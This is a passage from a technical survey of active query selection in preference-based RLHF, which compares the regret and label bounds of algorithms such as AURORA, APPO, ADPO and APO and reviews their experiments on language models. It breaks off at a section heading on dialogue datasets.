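Sekhari and colleagues allow an adversary to pick the prompts, each of which has A possible responses. They assume that the learner has a class of functions containing the true preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each function gives the difference in reward between two responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. A regression method updates its estimate after every label. For each new prompt, AURORA takes these steps:

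1. Find all the functions that are still plausible. On the duels labelled so far, their total squared difference from the estimates made at the time must be at most a limit ρ.
2. List the response that each plausible function ranks first. These responses are the candidates.
3. If there is only one candidate, show it twice and don't request a label.
4. If there are several, draw both responses from the candidates and request a label.

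At first, step 4 draws each candidate with equal probability. AURORA keeps a running total of how much reward these draws may have lost. When the total reaches √(AT/ρ), it starts favoring candidates with high estimated rewards, so poor ones rarely appear. The two draws are independent, so AURORA sometimes asks for a label comparing a response with itself. With two equally likely candidates, this happens half the time. These labels carry no information, so a developer would want to skip them.

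The main theorem requires that, on every prompt, the best response be ahead of the runner-up by at least a minimal gap Δ in reward. Suppose two candidates remain. The true function puts the best one ahead by at least Δ, while some other plausible function ranks the other one first, so the two functions disagree about this pair by at least Δ. Labels on such pairs gradually rule out the wrong functions. How often a disagreement this large can recur depends on the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of queries in which each query can still reveal something the earlier ones left open.

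With high probability, and ignoring logarithms, the theorem gives

regret ≤ min{ √(AρT), A²ρ² · dim / Δ }

labels ≤ min{ T, A³ρ³ · dim² / Δ² }

where dim is the eluder dimension. AURORA doesn't need to know Δ. It simply stops asking once one candidate remains, which happens sooner when the gaps are large. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that the dependence on Δ is close to the best possible. For any algorithm whose regret is always of order √(AT) or less, there is a problem that requires on the order of A/Δ² labels.

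The dependence on the number of responses, *A*, is much worse. For a linear reward with *d* features, ρ and the eluder dimension are both of order *d*, so the bound on labels is A³d⁵/Δ². With ten responses, 100 features and a gap Δ of 0.1, the bound is 10¹⁵ labels.

A minimal gap is also a strong assumption for language models, which can easily produce two almost equally good answers to the same question. A second theorem drops this assumption, but its bound on labels includes the square of the number of prompts whose gap is at most some small ε, multiplied by ρ/A. If ρ equals A and a thousand prompts in a million have gaps that small, the bound reaches a million labels, which is no better than labelling every prompt.

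### APPO: asking while a difference is uncertain

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the number of responses from the bounds by assuming a reward that is linear in known features, as APO does. In their setting, prompts come at random from a fixed distribution. Each round of APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization) works as follows:

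1. Estimate the reward weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood from the labelled duels.
2. Draw an opponent a′ uniformly at random from all the responses.
3. For each response *a*, let z be the feature difference φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) and compute an optimistic estimate of its lead over the opponent, with a ceiling of 2: D̂(a) = z · θ̂ + c · √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z). Pick the response with the highest D̂.
4. If the square root for that response is at most a threshold Γ, show the pair without requesting a label and leave the policy unchanged.
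5. Otherwise, draw a new first response from the current policy, request a label for the duel and add its feature difference to Σ. Then update the policy:

π_new(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) · exp(η · D̂(a))

Σ records the directions that the labelled duels have covered, and *c* sets the width of the confidence interval. The policy update raises the probability of responses with a high optimistic lead, at a rate set by η.

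The minimal gap has a different role here. Ji and colleagues set Γ so that 2cΓ is less than Δ. They show that in a round without a label, the first response loses at most 2cΓ compared with the best one. But any response that isn't the best loses at least Δ, so the loss must be exactly zero. (Exact ties don't matter, because Δ is the smallest gap that isn't zero.) All the regret therefore comes from labelled rounds, and the bounds stop growing with T:

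regret ≤ Õ(d²/Δ), labels ≤ Õ(d²/Δ²)

This argument works only if the learner knows Δ in advance. If the learner overestimates Δ, the threshold is too loose and APPO may keep showing inferior responses without ever requesting labels for them. If it assumes half the true Δ, it may request four times as many labels. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when Δ is unknown, but the search uses labels too, and the theorem's count doesn't include those.

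The proof bounds the number of labels by assuming that every labelled duel has an uncertainty above Γ. The squared uncertainties can add up to only about *d*, ignoring logarithms, so there can be at most about d/Γ² labels, which is d²/Δ² with Γ of order Δ/√d. However, APPO tests one pair and then redraws the first response before requesting the label, so the labelled pair may have low uncertainty, or even be the second response paired with itself. Because the proof treats the tested and labelled pairs as the same, it doesn't fully establish the bound for the algorithm as written.

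APPO's test can also request labels that AURORA would skip. Suppose one response is ahead of all the others by 0.8, give or take 0.2, and Δ is 0.1. Every plausible reward function ranks this response first, so AURORA doesn't request a label. APPO keeps requesting labels for such pairs until the margin of error is below 0.05.

The two regret bounds also use different definitions of regret. Sekhari and colleagues count the loss from both responses, while Ji and colleagues count only the loss from the first, arguing that users pick the response they prefer from those offered. If both responses counted, APPO's regret would grow linearly with T, because APPO shows a random second response in every round, including rounds without a label.

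### What the query bound means in numbers

With 100 features and a minimal gap of 0.1, d²/Δ² is a million labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A gap of 0.1 means that labellers prefer the best response to the runner-up 52.5% of the time. Even if the learner compared only those two responses, it would need about 400 labels for the win rate to differ from 50% by one standard error, and halving the gap would quadruple that number.

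Ji and colleagues later tested ADPO, a version of APPO for language models, on a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The formula's figure of one million labels is 16 times that. With 100 features, the formula gives fewer than 62,000 labels only if the gap is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% win rate over the runner-up on the closest prompt. With a gap of 0.1 and 4,000 features, a more typical size for the last layer of a language model, it gives 1.6 billion labels.

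The bound is far larger than d²/Δ² because the proof multiplies this term by 64, κ² and several logarithmic terms with large coefficients. If reward differences are at most 2, κ² is about 91, and the full bound for 100 features and a gap of 0.1 exceeds 10¹⁶.

These figures can't predict how many labels ADPO will save because, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, their analysis doesn't apply directly to it. The formula does give a sense of scale. Doubling the number of features or halving the gap quadruples the number of labels, while a longer stream of prompts adds none once the learner knows enough. A developer with a small, fixed pool of prompts may never reach that point.

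### When a fixed dataset is enough

Standard RLHF collects a batch of comparisons without any of these methods. Whether that is enough depends on coverage, which is how well the responses in the dataset represent those the final policy might give.

If the reference policy produces the best response to a prompt once in a million samples, an ordinary dataset will almost certainly not contain it, and a training method can learn its value only by generalizing from other responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied learning from fixed preference data without a KL penalty. Their pessimistic approach uses cautious estimates of reward, so that a policy can't score well merely because the data contain little evidence against it. Pessimistic methods generally need data that cover a good policy, but not every possible policy.

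A KL penalty makes good coverage easier to achieve. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the optimal policy under the penalty stays close to the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength β, the optimal policy can multiply or divide a response's probability by at most e^(1/β). When β is 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million response can rise to a probability of at most 2.2%. A response that the data are likely to miss can therefore add little to the policy's expected reward.

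They measure coverage by comparing the reference policy with the distributions μ₁ and μ₂ of the first and second responses in the dataset:

C = max over x, a, a′ of π_ref(a | x) · π_ref(a′ | x) / [μ₁(a | x) · μ₂(a′ | x)]

If the reference policy writes both responses, as it does in the first round of standard RLHF, C is 1. If another model writes them and produces some kind of answer 100 times less often than the reference policy would, C is at least 10,000, because both responses in a pair could be of that kind. (Wu and colleagues define μ₁ and μ₂ by frequencies in the dataset, which would make C infinite if any possible response were missing. The coefficient is more useful if they stand for the distributions that generated the data.)

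Their theorem for the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class of N functions. A policy trained on *m* comparisons is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the optimum if

m ≥ 6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

With a KL penalty, halving the loss takes twice as many comparisons, whereas without one it usually takes four times as many. The policy comes directly from the maximum-likelihood reward estimate, with no pessimism.

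The theorem shows that passive data from the reference policy can in principle be enough to reach a fast rate, without any special choice of comparisons. Active selection can still be useful because the constant in the bound can be enormous. The factor 6η · e^(2η+1) is about 120 for η = 1 and about 80 billion for η = 10.

### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

Wu and colleagues also study a learner that collects its data as it goes. In each round, it receives a random prompt and draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a labeller compares the two. The learner then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the policy that would be optimal if the estimate were correct. They call the method greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty.

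In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner can permanently abandon a good arm that does poorly in its first few trials. The KL penalty prevents this by keeping each response's probability at or above e^(−η) times its probability under the reference policy. One response in every duel also comes directly from the reference policy. The learner therefore keeps exploring without having to plan it.

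The regret bound is

regret ≤ O( e^η · dim · log(NT/δ) )

This bound grows with log T, while bounds for bandits without the penalty typically grow with √T. The improvement comes from the shape of the objective, which makes the loss near the optimum proportional to the square of the error in the reward estimate. If the error after *t* rounds is about 1/√t, the loss in that round is about 1/t, and these losses add up to roughly log T.

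The theorem assumes that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true one, that prompts come from a fixed distribution, and that every round has a label. It therefore doesn't show how to skip labels. Regret includes the KL penalty and is averaged over prompts, so it can be high on rare prompts even when the bound holds.

The theorem's regret bound is also weak when the penalty is light, meaning η is large. With all the other factors set to 1, e^η · log T falls below √T after about 200 rounds for η = 1, but only after about 300 billion for η = 10. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at η = 1, with six actions and five-dimensional features. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher cumulative regret than methods with an uncertainty bonus. This supports the theorem when the penalty is strong, but doesn't test it when the penalty is light.

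A policy that is optimal under the penalty may also choose poor responses often. If the reference policy gives equal probability to two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy at η = 1 picks the better one only 73% of the time. Greedy sampling can match this policy with little regret, but the policy still has a suboptimality gap of 0.27, and this gap is what AE-Borda and APO aim to reduce.

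### Random rewards and planned batches

If the KL penalty is light or absent, the learner still has to explore, and finding the most uncertain comparison can be computationally difficult. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies labellers who compare whole trajectories, such as sequences of a robot's movements. The learner has to find policies that produce the trajectories it shows, and searching for the most informative pair of policies is intractable even in problems with a finite number of states.

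Their algorithm RPO (Randomized Preference Optimization) uses a form of Thompson sampling instead. It estimates the reward weights, then draws random weights from a distribution centered on the estimate and wider in directions with less data. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that does well under the random weights, and a labeller compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. If the estimate is poor in some direction, some draws will favor policies that explore that direction. A second version, for when only the final policy matters, centers the draws on zero instead of the estimate.

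The regret of the first version is of order √(κd³T), ignoring logarithms. The lowest possible rate for linear dueling bandits grows with *d* instead of d^(3/2). With 100 features, the difference is a factor of 10, so RPO's bound guarantees the same average regret only after 100 times as many rounds. RPO's advantage is that it can use existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

RPO requests a label in every round. To reduce the number of labels, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collect trajectory pairs in batches and choose among them by optimal experimental design, a statistical method for picking measurements that are informative as a set. Choosing pairs as a set matters because the most uncertain pairs can be near-duplicates. Suppose ten pairs have the same feature difference, of length 1. Each starts with an uncertainty of 1 by APO's measure. Labeling one pair lowers the uncertainty of each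 of the others to 0.71, and after nine labels the last pair's uncertainty is 0.32. A learner that ranks the pairs separately might label all ten, while one that accounts for the overlap would move on to other directions.

Labellers can also work on a batch in parallel instead of waiting for the model to update after every answer. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found in experiments that the batch algorithm performed about as well as RPO while using far fewer queries. A developer with a pool of prompts and responses avoids much of the difficulty they address, because the developer can compute the uncertainty of every available pair.

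### Labels on lopsided pairs

The choice of opponent matters too, because a label carries little information when one response is strongly favored over the other. Zhang and colleagues call this saturation. Their algorithm and the one from Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid such pairs in different ways.

SI-CDB, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, picks the response with the highest estimated reward as the first in the pair. To choose the second, it adds a response's estimated reward to twice the amount by which the first response's lead over it might be smaller than estimated. Consider three possible opponents:

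| Estimated reward of opponent | How much smaller the lead might be | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| −3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

SI-CDB picks the second opponent. The first is slightly better, but the learner can already predict how it compares. The third is the most uncertain, but it is so poor that a label would probably provide little information.

GINOP, from Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses both responses at once. It scores each pair by adding the two estimated rewards to the largest disagreement among plausible reward functions about the difference in reward between the responses, then picks the pair with the highest score. The disagreement is zero when a response is paired with itself, which favors pairs of different responses.

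Zhang and colleagues explain that their proof has to count the loss from both responses because the label stays informative when both losses are small. If only the first response is good, the second may be so bad that the label is predictable. This applies to APPO, whose regret counts only the first response and whose opponent is random.

For linear rewards between −B and B, the regret bound for SI-CDB is of order

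d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)²

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The first term contains no exponential factor, but the second one does. With 100 features and B = 5, the second term is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴. Since two responses can lose at most 20 points of reward per round, the bound is uninformative until the learner has seen about six trillion duels. With B = 1, the second term is about 900,000, and the first overtakes it after roughly 80 million rounds.

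The corresponding bound for GINOP is d√T + κd³. Its first term matches a known lower bound, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. That conclusion is about how regret grows when T is large. In their linear simulation, with 10 features and 2,000 rounds, the first term is about 900, including its constant of 2, and the second is at least 4,000 because κ is at least 4. GINOP had lower regret than the earlier linear algorithms in that simulation, which is evidence for its selection rule, but the theorem's leading term can't explain the result.

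Unlike AURORA and APPO, which have rules for declining a label, both algorithms request one in every round. Their theorems concern which pairs to show.

### Which results conflict

The theorems differ in who chooses the prompts, when the learner asks for a label and what counts as a loss. The bounds below omit constants and most logarithmic factors. Except for greedy sampling, they assume linear rewards.

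| Method | Prompts | When it requests a label | What counts as regret | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | In any order | While several responses could be best | Both responses | Smaller of √(AdT) and A²d³/Δ |
| APPO | At random | While uncertainty exceeds Γ | First response | d²/Δ |
| Greedy sampling | At random | Every round | Current policy, with KL penalty | e^η · dim · log(NT) |
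| RPO | Random starting states | Every round | Both policies | √(κd³T) |
| SI-CDB | One at a time | Every round | Both responses | d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)² |
| GINOP | None | Every round | Average of both responses | d√T + κd³ |

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, following Das and colleagues, claim that a factor of √κ reappears in regret bounds even if the learner uses more refined confidence sets. The bounds for SI-CDB and GINOP contradict this as a general claim about the leading term.

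The two papers from September 2026 also take different approaches to an earlier technique, the localized eluder dimension. Ben Yahmed and colleagues criticize it because in generalized linear models it can leave a regret term that grows in proportion to T. Zhang and colleagues build on it, but the criticism does not apply to their extension, which separately bounds the number of rounds in which the reward estimates are far off. For linear rewards, this number grows only logarithmically with T.

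Sekhari and colleagues prove that some problems with A possible responses need on the order of A/Δ² labels. This is consistent with APPO's bound of d²/Δ², even though A doesn't appear in it. The hard problems in their proof have A unrelated responses, which a linear model needs about A features to represent. For these problems, d² is therefore about A², so APPO's bound is no lower than theirs.

The result on greedy sampling concerns a different loss, so it is not an argument against active prompt selection. Wu and colleagues bound an average loss, so a learner could fail on the one odd prompt in the example from Das and colleagues and still satisfy the bound.

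## Applying the algorithms to language models, with tests where the true reward is known

AE-Borda, APO and APPO need to score every possible response to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so no algorithm can score them all. The versions researchers run on language models keep the general idea of each method but replace most of the parts the proofs depend on.

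### What breaks when an action is a whole text

Mehta and colleagues list three problems with using AE-Borda on language models. One is that it picks the opponent at random, and random text would nearly always be gibberish. Another is that neural networks train on batches, so labeling one comparison and retraining before choosing the next would be very inefficient.

The third problem is computing the confidence interval. Kernel regression and linear models have exact formulas for a prediction's uncertainty, but language models don't. The usual approximations need extra memory, which is already scarce when training a large model.

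### AE-Borda-DPO

AE-Borda-DPO, their version for language models, draws opponents from the reference policy. A response's Borda value is then its chance of beating a typical answer from the model as it was before preference training. In their main experiments, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 96 prompts at random from the pool.
2. For each prompt, sample several candidate responses from the current policy and several opponents from the reference policy.
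3. For each candidate, compute an upper and a lower bound on its average chance of beating the opponents.
4. Score each prompt by the difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound, and keep the 32 prompts with the highest scores.
5. For each of these, pair the candidate with the highest upper bound with a random one of the sampled opponents, and request a label.
6. Update the policy with one DPO step on the 32 labelled pairs.

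The bounds come from DPO's implicit reward. Suppose a prompt has one candidate with an implicit reward of 0.5 ± 0.8, and opponents whose implicit rewards are known to be 0. The logistic function converts the interval's endpoints, 1.3 and −0.3, into win probabilities of 0.79 and 0.43, so the prompt's score is their difference, 0.36. If the candidate's implicit reward were 5 with the same uncertainty, the win probabilities would be 0.997 and 0.985, and the score would be only 0.01.

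The rule therefore skips prompts on which the policy is already much better than the reference policy, which avoids wasting labels on predictable duels. But the opposing responses always come from the reference policy, so if training goes well, more and more duels become predictable and the labels become less useful. Drawing both responses from the current policy would keep the duels closer.

The theorem for AE-Borda doesn't cover AE-Borda-DPO. AE-Borda's intervals contain the true values with high probability, but AE-Borda-DPO uses approximate intervals that have no such guarantee. AE-Borda's final policy also chooses the response with the highest lower bound, while AE-Borda-DPO's final policy is the language model after its last update.

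### AE-DPO, for existing datasets

Many experiments on preference learning use datasets that people have already labelled. The learner pretends not to know the labels and reveals one whenever it "requests" it. Mehta and colleagues designed a second algorithm, AE-DPO, for such data. It scores a prompt by the interval for the implicit reward itself:

score(x) = max over a of r_upper(x, a) − max over a of r_lower(x, a)

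The maximum is taken over the responses in the dataset, usually two per prompt. AE-DPO draws 128 unlabelled pairs, reveals the labels of the 32 with the highest scores and takes a DPO step. The dataset fixes the pair of responses for each prompt, so AE-DPO chooses only the prompt. Its score also leaves out the logistic function, so both candidates in the last example would score 1.6.

Mehta and colleagues say they could not test AE-Borda-DPO on these datasets because developers usually obtain the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the same dataset. If that training worked perfectly, the reference policy would reproduce the preferred response to every prompt. The opponent would then win every duel, so every label would be the same and the algorithm could learn nothing from them.

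Real fine-tuning is far from perfect, so this argument describes an extreme case. A simpler obstacle is that AE-Borda-DPO generates new responses, while a fixed dataset has labels only for the old ones. Testing it properly requires a person or a simulated labeller to judge new pairs during training.

### Practical APO

The practical version of APO also starts from a fixed pool of prompts with two responses each. Das and colleagues run every response through the fine-tuned language model once and store the feature difference z for each pair. Before each batch, the algorithm computes the uncertainty √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z) for every pair and requests labels for the B most uncertain pairs. It then adds the labelled feature differences to the matrix V and updates the reward model by gradient descent. When the labelling budget runs out, PPO trains the policy on the final reward model.

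The experiments use a regularizer λ of only 0.00001, which makes the rule strongly favor new directions. For a feature difference of length 1, the uncertainty is 316 before any labels and 1 after a label on that pair. A second pair that points almost the same way, but has a component of 0.1 in an unexplored direction, still has an uncertainty of 32. The algorithm therefore uses its first labels to cover as many directions as possible.

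For the first batch, V is λ times the identity matrix, so the algorithm ranks pairs by the length of z and picks those whose two responses have the most different features.

### ADPO

ADPO is the language-model version of APPO from Ji and colleagues. It receives pairs of responses in batches and computes the difference between the two implicit rewards for each pair. If the difference is at most a threshold, usually 1.5, it requests a label. Otherwise, it takes the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner and trains on this pseudo-label as though a person had given it.

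An earlier version of the paper prints this rule with the inequality reversed, so that ADPO would request labels only when it was confident. The surrounding text and the results show that Ji and colleagues intended the opposite. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8 increased the number of labels from 16,000 to 43,000, but under the printed rule it would have reduced the number.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1.5 corresponds to a predicted 82% chance that the response with the higher reward wins. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy and every implicit reward is zero, so ADPO requests a label for every pair. It begins to skip labels once training has made the implicit rewards in some pairs differ enough.

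ADPO's test measures something different from APPO's. APPO requests a label when it has little data about a comparison, even if it predicts a clear winner. ADPO requests one when it predicts a close result, even if it has plenty of data. The following table compares ADPO with AE-DPO on three prompts, with the uncertainty of each implicit reward after the ± sign:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | AE-DPO's score | ADPO's decision |
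|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.2 | Request a label |
| Prompt 2 | 2.0 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.2 | 0.4 | Use its own prediction |
| Prompt 3 | 3.0 ± 1.5 | 0.5 ± 1.5 | 3.0 | Use its own prediction |

ADPO requests a label only for prompt 1, which AE-DPO ranks last because the model's estimates for the two responses are close and have little uncertainty. For prompt 3, response 2 could be the better one, but ADPO doesn't request a label to check. ADPO implicitly relies on all the predictions being about equally uncertain, in which case a small difference would be a reasonable sign that the winner is in doubt.

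Pseudo-labels can also reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 18% of the pseudo-labels just above the threshold are wrong. A person's label would correct these errors quickly, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. ADPO instead trains the model to be more confident in them. The damage from each wrong pseudo-label is limited because its weight is at most 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model scores equally.

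Ji and colleagues found that ADPO did worse without pseudo-labels, so any advantage over ordinary DPO may come partly from training on the model's own predictions as well as from carefully choosing which comparisons to label.

### Estimating what the model doesn't know

Dropout takes the least compute of the methods that try to measure epistemic uncertainty. It randomly switches off some of a network's units, here 5% of those in one layer near the output. Mehta and colleagues run the same text through the model several times with different units switched off and measure how much the log-probability of each token varies. If the predictions barely change, they treat the model as certain. The upper and lower bounds lie four standard deviations above and below the mean.

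AE-DPO adds up the standard deviations of all the tokens in a response. This is correct if the tokens' errors are perfectly correlated, but otherwise it overstates the uncertainty of long responses. If the errors are independent, a response four times as long should be only twice as uncertain, but the sum makes it four times as uncertain. AE-DPO may therefore favor prompts with long responses even when their labels are no more useful. Taking the standard deviation of the whole response's log-probability across dropout patterns would avoid this problem.

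The printed formula for the standard deviation also doesn't subtract the mean. As written, it would give any improbable token a high uncertainty, even if all the dropout patterns agreed exactly. This may be only a misprint, since the text calls the quantity a standard deviation.

Mehta and colleagues checked the estimates on 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by measuring the variance of the model's log-probability for a correct answer, an incorrect answer and no answer. Incorrect answers had the highest variance. Correct answers had lower variance when the model tended to answer, but high variance when it tended to abstain.

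They conclude that the estimates are at least correlated with the model's knowledge. This is encouraging but not enough for active learning. An answer's log-probability can vary more just because the answer is unlikely, and the test concerns facts rather than preferences. It also doesn't show that labels reduce the variance, as they should if the variance reflects epistemic uncertainty rather than noise.

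The more traditional approach is to train an ensemble of models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In an early test on language models, Gleave and Irving (2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*) trained an ensemble of reward models on resampled data, each with a different random initialization of its final layer. Choosing comparisons by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the models' disagreement was only weakly correlated with their errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained language model.

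Dropout near the output could have the same weakness, since every dropout pattern uses the same representation of the text. If that representation omits a distinction that matters to labellers, all the patterns will miss it, and the estimated uncertainty will be low.

Epistemic neural networks add a small network to an existing model. The small network receives a random input, and the variation in the output across random inputs represents uncertainty. Mehta and colleagues found in initial studies that this worked about as well as dropout, and they chose dropout because it needs less memory. Ensembles need more memory than either, since each member needs its own copy of the model or at least a separate set of adapter weights (small add-ons trained in place of the full network).

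APO is close to a last-layer Bayesian method, which keeps the language model fixed and treats only the weights of the final layer as uncertain. If those weights have a normal prior with variance 1/λ, the square of APO's theoretical uncertainty, zᵀ H⁻¹ z, is the standard approximation to the variance of the reward difference after seeing the labels. The practical version replaces H with V, which treats all labels as equally informative.

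This method has a clear advantage over dropout because its uncertainty is guaranteed to shrink in the directions the labels have covered. It also takes little compute and needs no extra training. But it assumes that the fixed features contain everything relevant to the reward, so it can't measure uncertainty about the features.

### Near-duplicates within a batch

Practical APO keeps V fixed while choosing a batch, so it can waste labels on several near-duplicate pairs. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this waste by choosing the pairs in each batch jointly.

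APO could easily reduce this duplication by updating V after each choice, without waiting for the label, because V doesn't depend on the labels. Near-duplicates of that choice would then rank lower. Methods based on dropout or ensembles can't do this directly, because their uncertainty estimates change only after training on the label.

AE-Borda-DPO and AE-DPO first draw a random subset of 96 or 128 prompts from the pool, which gives some protection against duplicates, since they are unlikely to land in the same subset unless they are common. But this also limits how selective the methods can be. If one prompt in ten is useful, a random batch of 32 contains about three useful prompts. AE-Borda-DPO keeps a third of the prompts it scores, so even perfect selection would raise this to between nine and ten.

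Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) identified redundant queries as a reason earlier attempts at Bayesian active learning had disappointed. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, they introduced BAL-PM, which adds a second term to the acquisition function. The first term favors pairs on which the preference model has high epistemic uncertainty. The second favors prompts that increase the entropy of the set chosen so far, spreading it more widely across the language model's feature space. A prompt that resembles many already chosen adds little entropy, so BAL-PM selects it only if its uncertainty is unusually high.

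BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection on two datasets of human preferences. This suggests that Gleave and Irving's negative finding doesn't apply to every method based on uncertainty. Some of the improvement comes from spreading the queries out, so the result doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates have become reliable.

### The cost of scoring candidates

Active selection needs fewer labels but more computation, and how much more depends on the method. If AE-Borda-DPO samples four candidates and four opponents for each prompt, it generates 768 responses to obtain 32 labels, while uniform sampling generates 64. Scoring every response with ten dropout patterns would add 7,680 passes through the model.

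Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic comparison, including both responses, costs one or two cents, so each response costs at most a cent. The 22 extra responses per label would then cost up to 22 cents, not counting the dropout passes. At that cost, active selection saves money once it reduces the number of labels by about 15% if a human label costs $1.30, or by about 69% if a label costs 10 cents. Methods that generate many candidates are therefore worthwhile mainly when labels are expensive.

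APO needs much less computation for a fixed pool. It runs each response through the model once, and each later round needs only matrix calculations on the stored features. If the developer updates the language model and wants new features or new responses, the developer has to repeat the first step. ADPO's scores take almost no extra computation, since DPO training already computes the log-probabilities. But ADPO trains on every pair, with or without a human label, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training.

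### AE-Borda on random functions

Researchers can measure a policy's true suboptimality gap only if they know the reward. They don't know it when the preferences come from humans, so in some experiments they choose a reward function and generate the preference labels from it. They can then check whether a selection rule finds the best action and identify the context where the policy does worst.

To test AE-Borda, Mehta and colleagues drew ten random smooth reward functions with a one-dimensional context and a one-dimensional action. They generated labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Each learner started with 25 random duels and continued until it had 500. They compared three ways of choosing the queries:

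| Method | Context | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-Borda | Random | Random | Random |
| UCB-Borda | Random | Highest upper bound | Random |
| AE-Borda | Most uncertain best value | Highest upper bound | Random |

All three methods used the same type of regression and the same rule for the final policy. Comparing the last two therefore isolates the value of choosing contexts, and comparing the first two isolates the value of choosing an action.

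AE-Borda had the lowest regret in both the median and the worst context. The worst-context result is expected from the theorem. The median result is more informative, because an algorithm that concentrates on difficult contexts could easily have done worse on ordinary ones.

The test conditions also favored active selection. The random functions vary about equally fast everywhere, so the regression model's uncertainty estimates are reliable across contexts. The test therefore can't show the harm that Char and colleagues reported when a model misestimates differences in difficulty. The problem is also small enough that 500 evenly spread duels would form a grid of about 22 by 22 over all combinations of context and action. Such even coverage is impossible with the thousands of features in a language model.

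The experiment also doesn't test the theorem exactly, because Mehta and colleagues used a Gaussian process designed for yes-or-no data instead of kernel ridge regression, and a different kernel from the one that generated the functions. The method evidently tolerates some mismatch between the model and the true function, at least when that function is smooth.

### Neural-ADB and nonlinear rewards

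Neural-ADB, from Verma and colleagues, fits the reward with a neural network, so it can't directly use the linear model's formula for uncertainty. It uses the network's gradient, which describes how the output for a prompt and response would change if each weight changed slightly. The difference between the two responses' gradients replaces the feature difference z. A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model in these gradients, so the algorithm can compute uncertainty in much the same way as APO.

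The gradients come from the network before training, so they stay fixed while the reward estimate improves. The final policy picks the response that the trained network scores highest.

Their theorem gives a rate of √(d̃/T), where d̃ measures how many directions the gradient differences cover. The rate leaves out κ, which multiplies the main term of the confidence interval that the algorithm uses to choose the second response. The bound can therefore be large even when √(d̃/T) is small.

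Neural-ADB's matrix of gradients is also much larger than APO's. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 4,096 input features has about 410,000 weights. Storing a matrix with a row and column for each weight would take about 670 gigabytes, so an implementation at this size needs a shortcut, such as keeping only the diagonal. Verma and colleagues report that Neural-ADB worked well on problems derived from synthetic preference datasets. These problems, like the random functions, can test whether the method handles nonlinear rewards, but not whether its features capture what people value in a text.

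### APO on film reviews

Das and colleagues tested APO on a text task with a computable reward, which was to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They labelled each comparison with a pre-trained sentiment classifier, always preferring the response it scored as more likely to be positive. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 8,000 reviews, then trained reward models on comparisons from a pool of 5,000 and tested them on another 2,000.

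The reward model trained on 5% of the pool chosen by APO (250 comparisons) was more accurate than one trained on a random 40% (2,000 comparisons). Das and colleagues also used PPO to train policies on reward models from the two methods, using 10% of the pool for APO and 40% for random selection, the amount that had given random selection its most accurate reward model. The APO policy won 60% of the comparisons between the two. The policy result therefore supports a fourfold reduction in labels, compared with the eightfold reduction found for reward model accuracy.

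These are large savings, but the task is unusually easy to learn from comparisons. Sentiment is one simple property that language models represent well. The classifier also makes no random mistakes, so even a near-tie gets a consistent label. A person would often choose at random between two almost equally positive reviews, so that label would contain much less information.

The result also provides little evidence about APO's theorem. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 features, so hundreds of directions can remain unexplored after 250 or 500 labels. APO is then mainly picking pairs that differ from earlier ones. The experiment supports this way of choosing training data for a simple reward, but a rule that aimed only for diversity might have done as well, and a comparison with random selection can't rule that out.

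Das and colleagues also compared APO with AE-DPO on the same task, and APO's policy beat the fine-tuned model most often. This doesn't settle their dispute with Mehta and colleagues over random opponents, because AE-DPO takes both responses from the dataset instead of using a random opponent. If each algorithm was trained as its designers describe, the policies also differ in training method as well as data, since APO fits a reward model and runs PPO while AE-DPO trains the policy directly.

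## Experiments on dialogue preference datasets

In the film-review task, a sentiment classifier defined a good response. Open-ended dialogue has no such standard, so researchers take preferences from an existing dataset or ask a language model to judge. Mehta et al., Das et al. and Ji et al. all report advantages for their methods on this kind of data. Ji et al. mainly test whether ADPO can match ordinary DPO with fewer labels. The other two teams give active and random selection the same number of labels and compare the resulting models.

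### Who labelled the datasets

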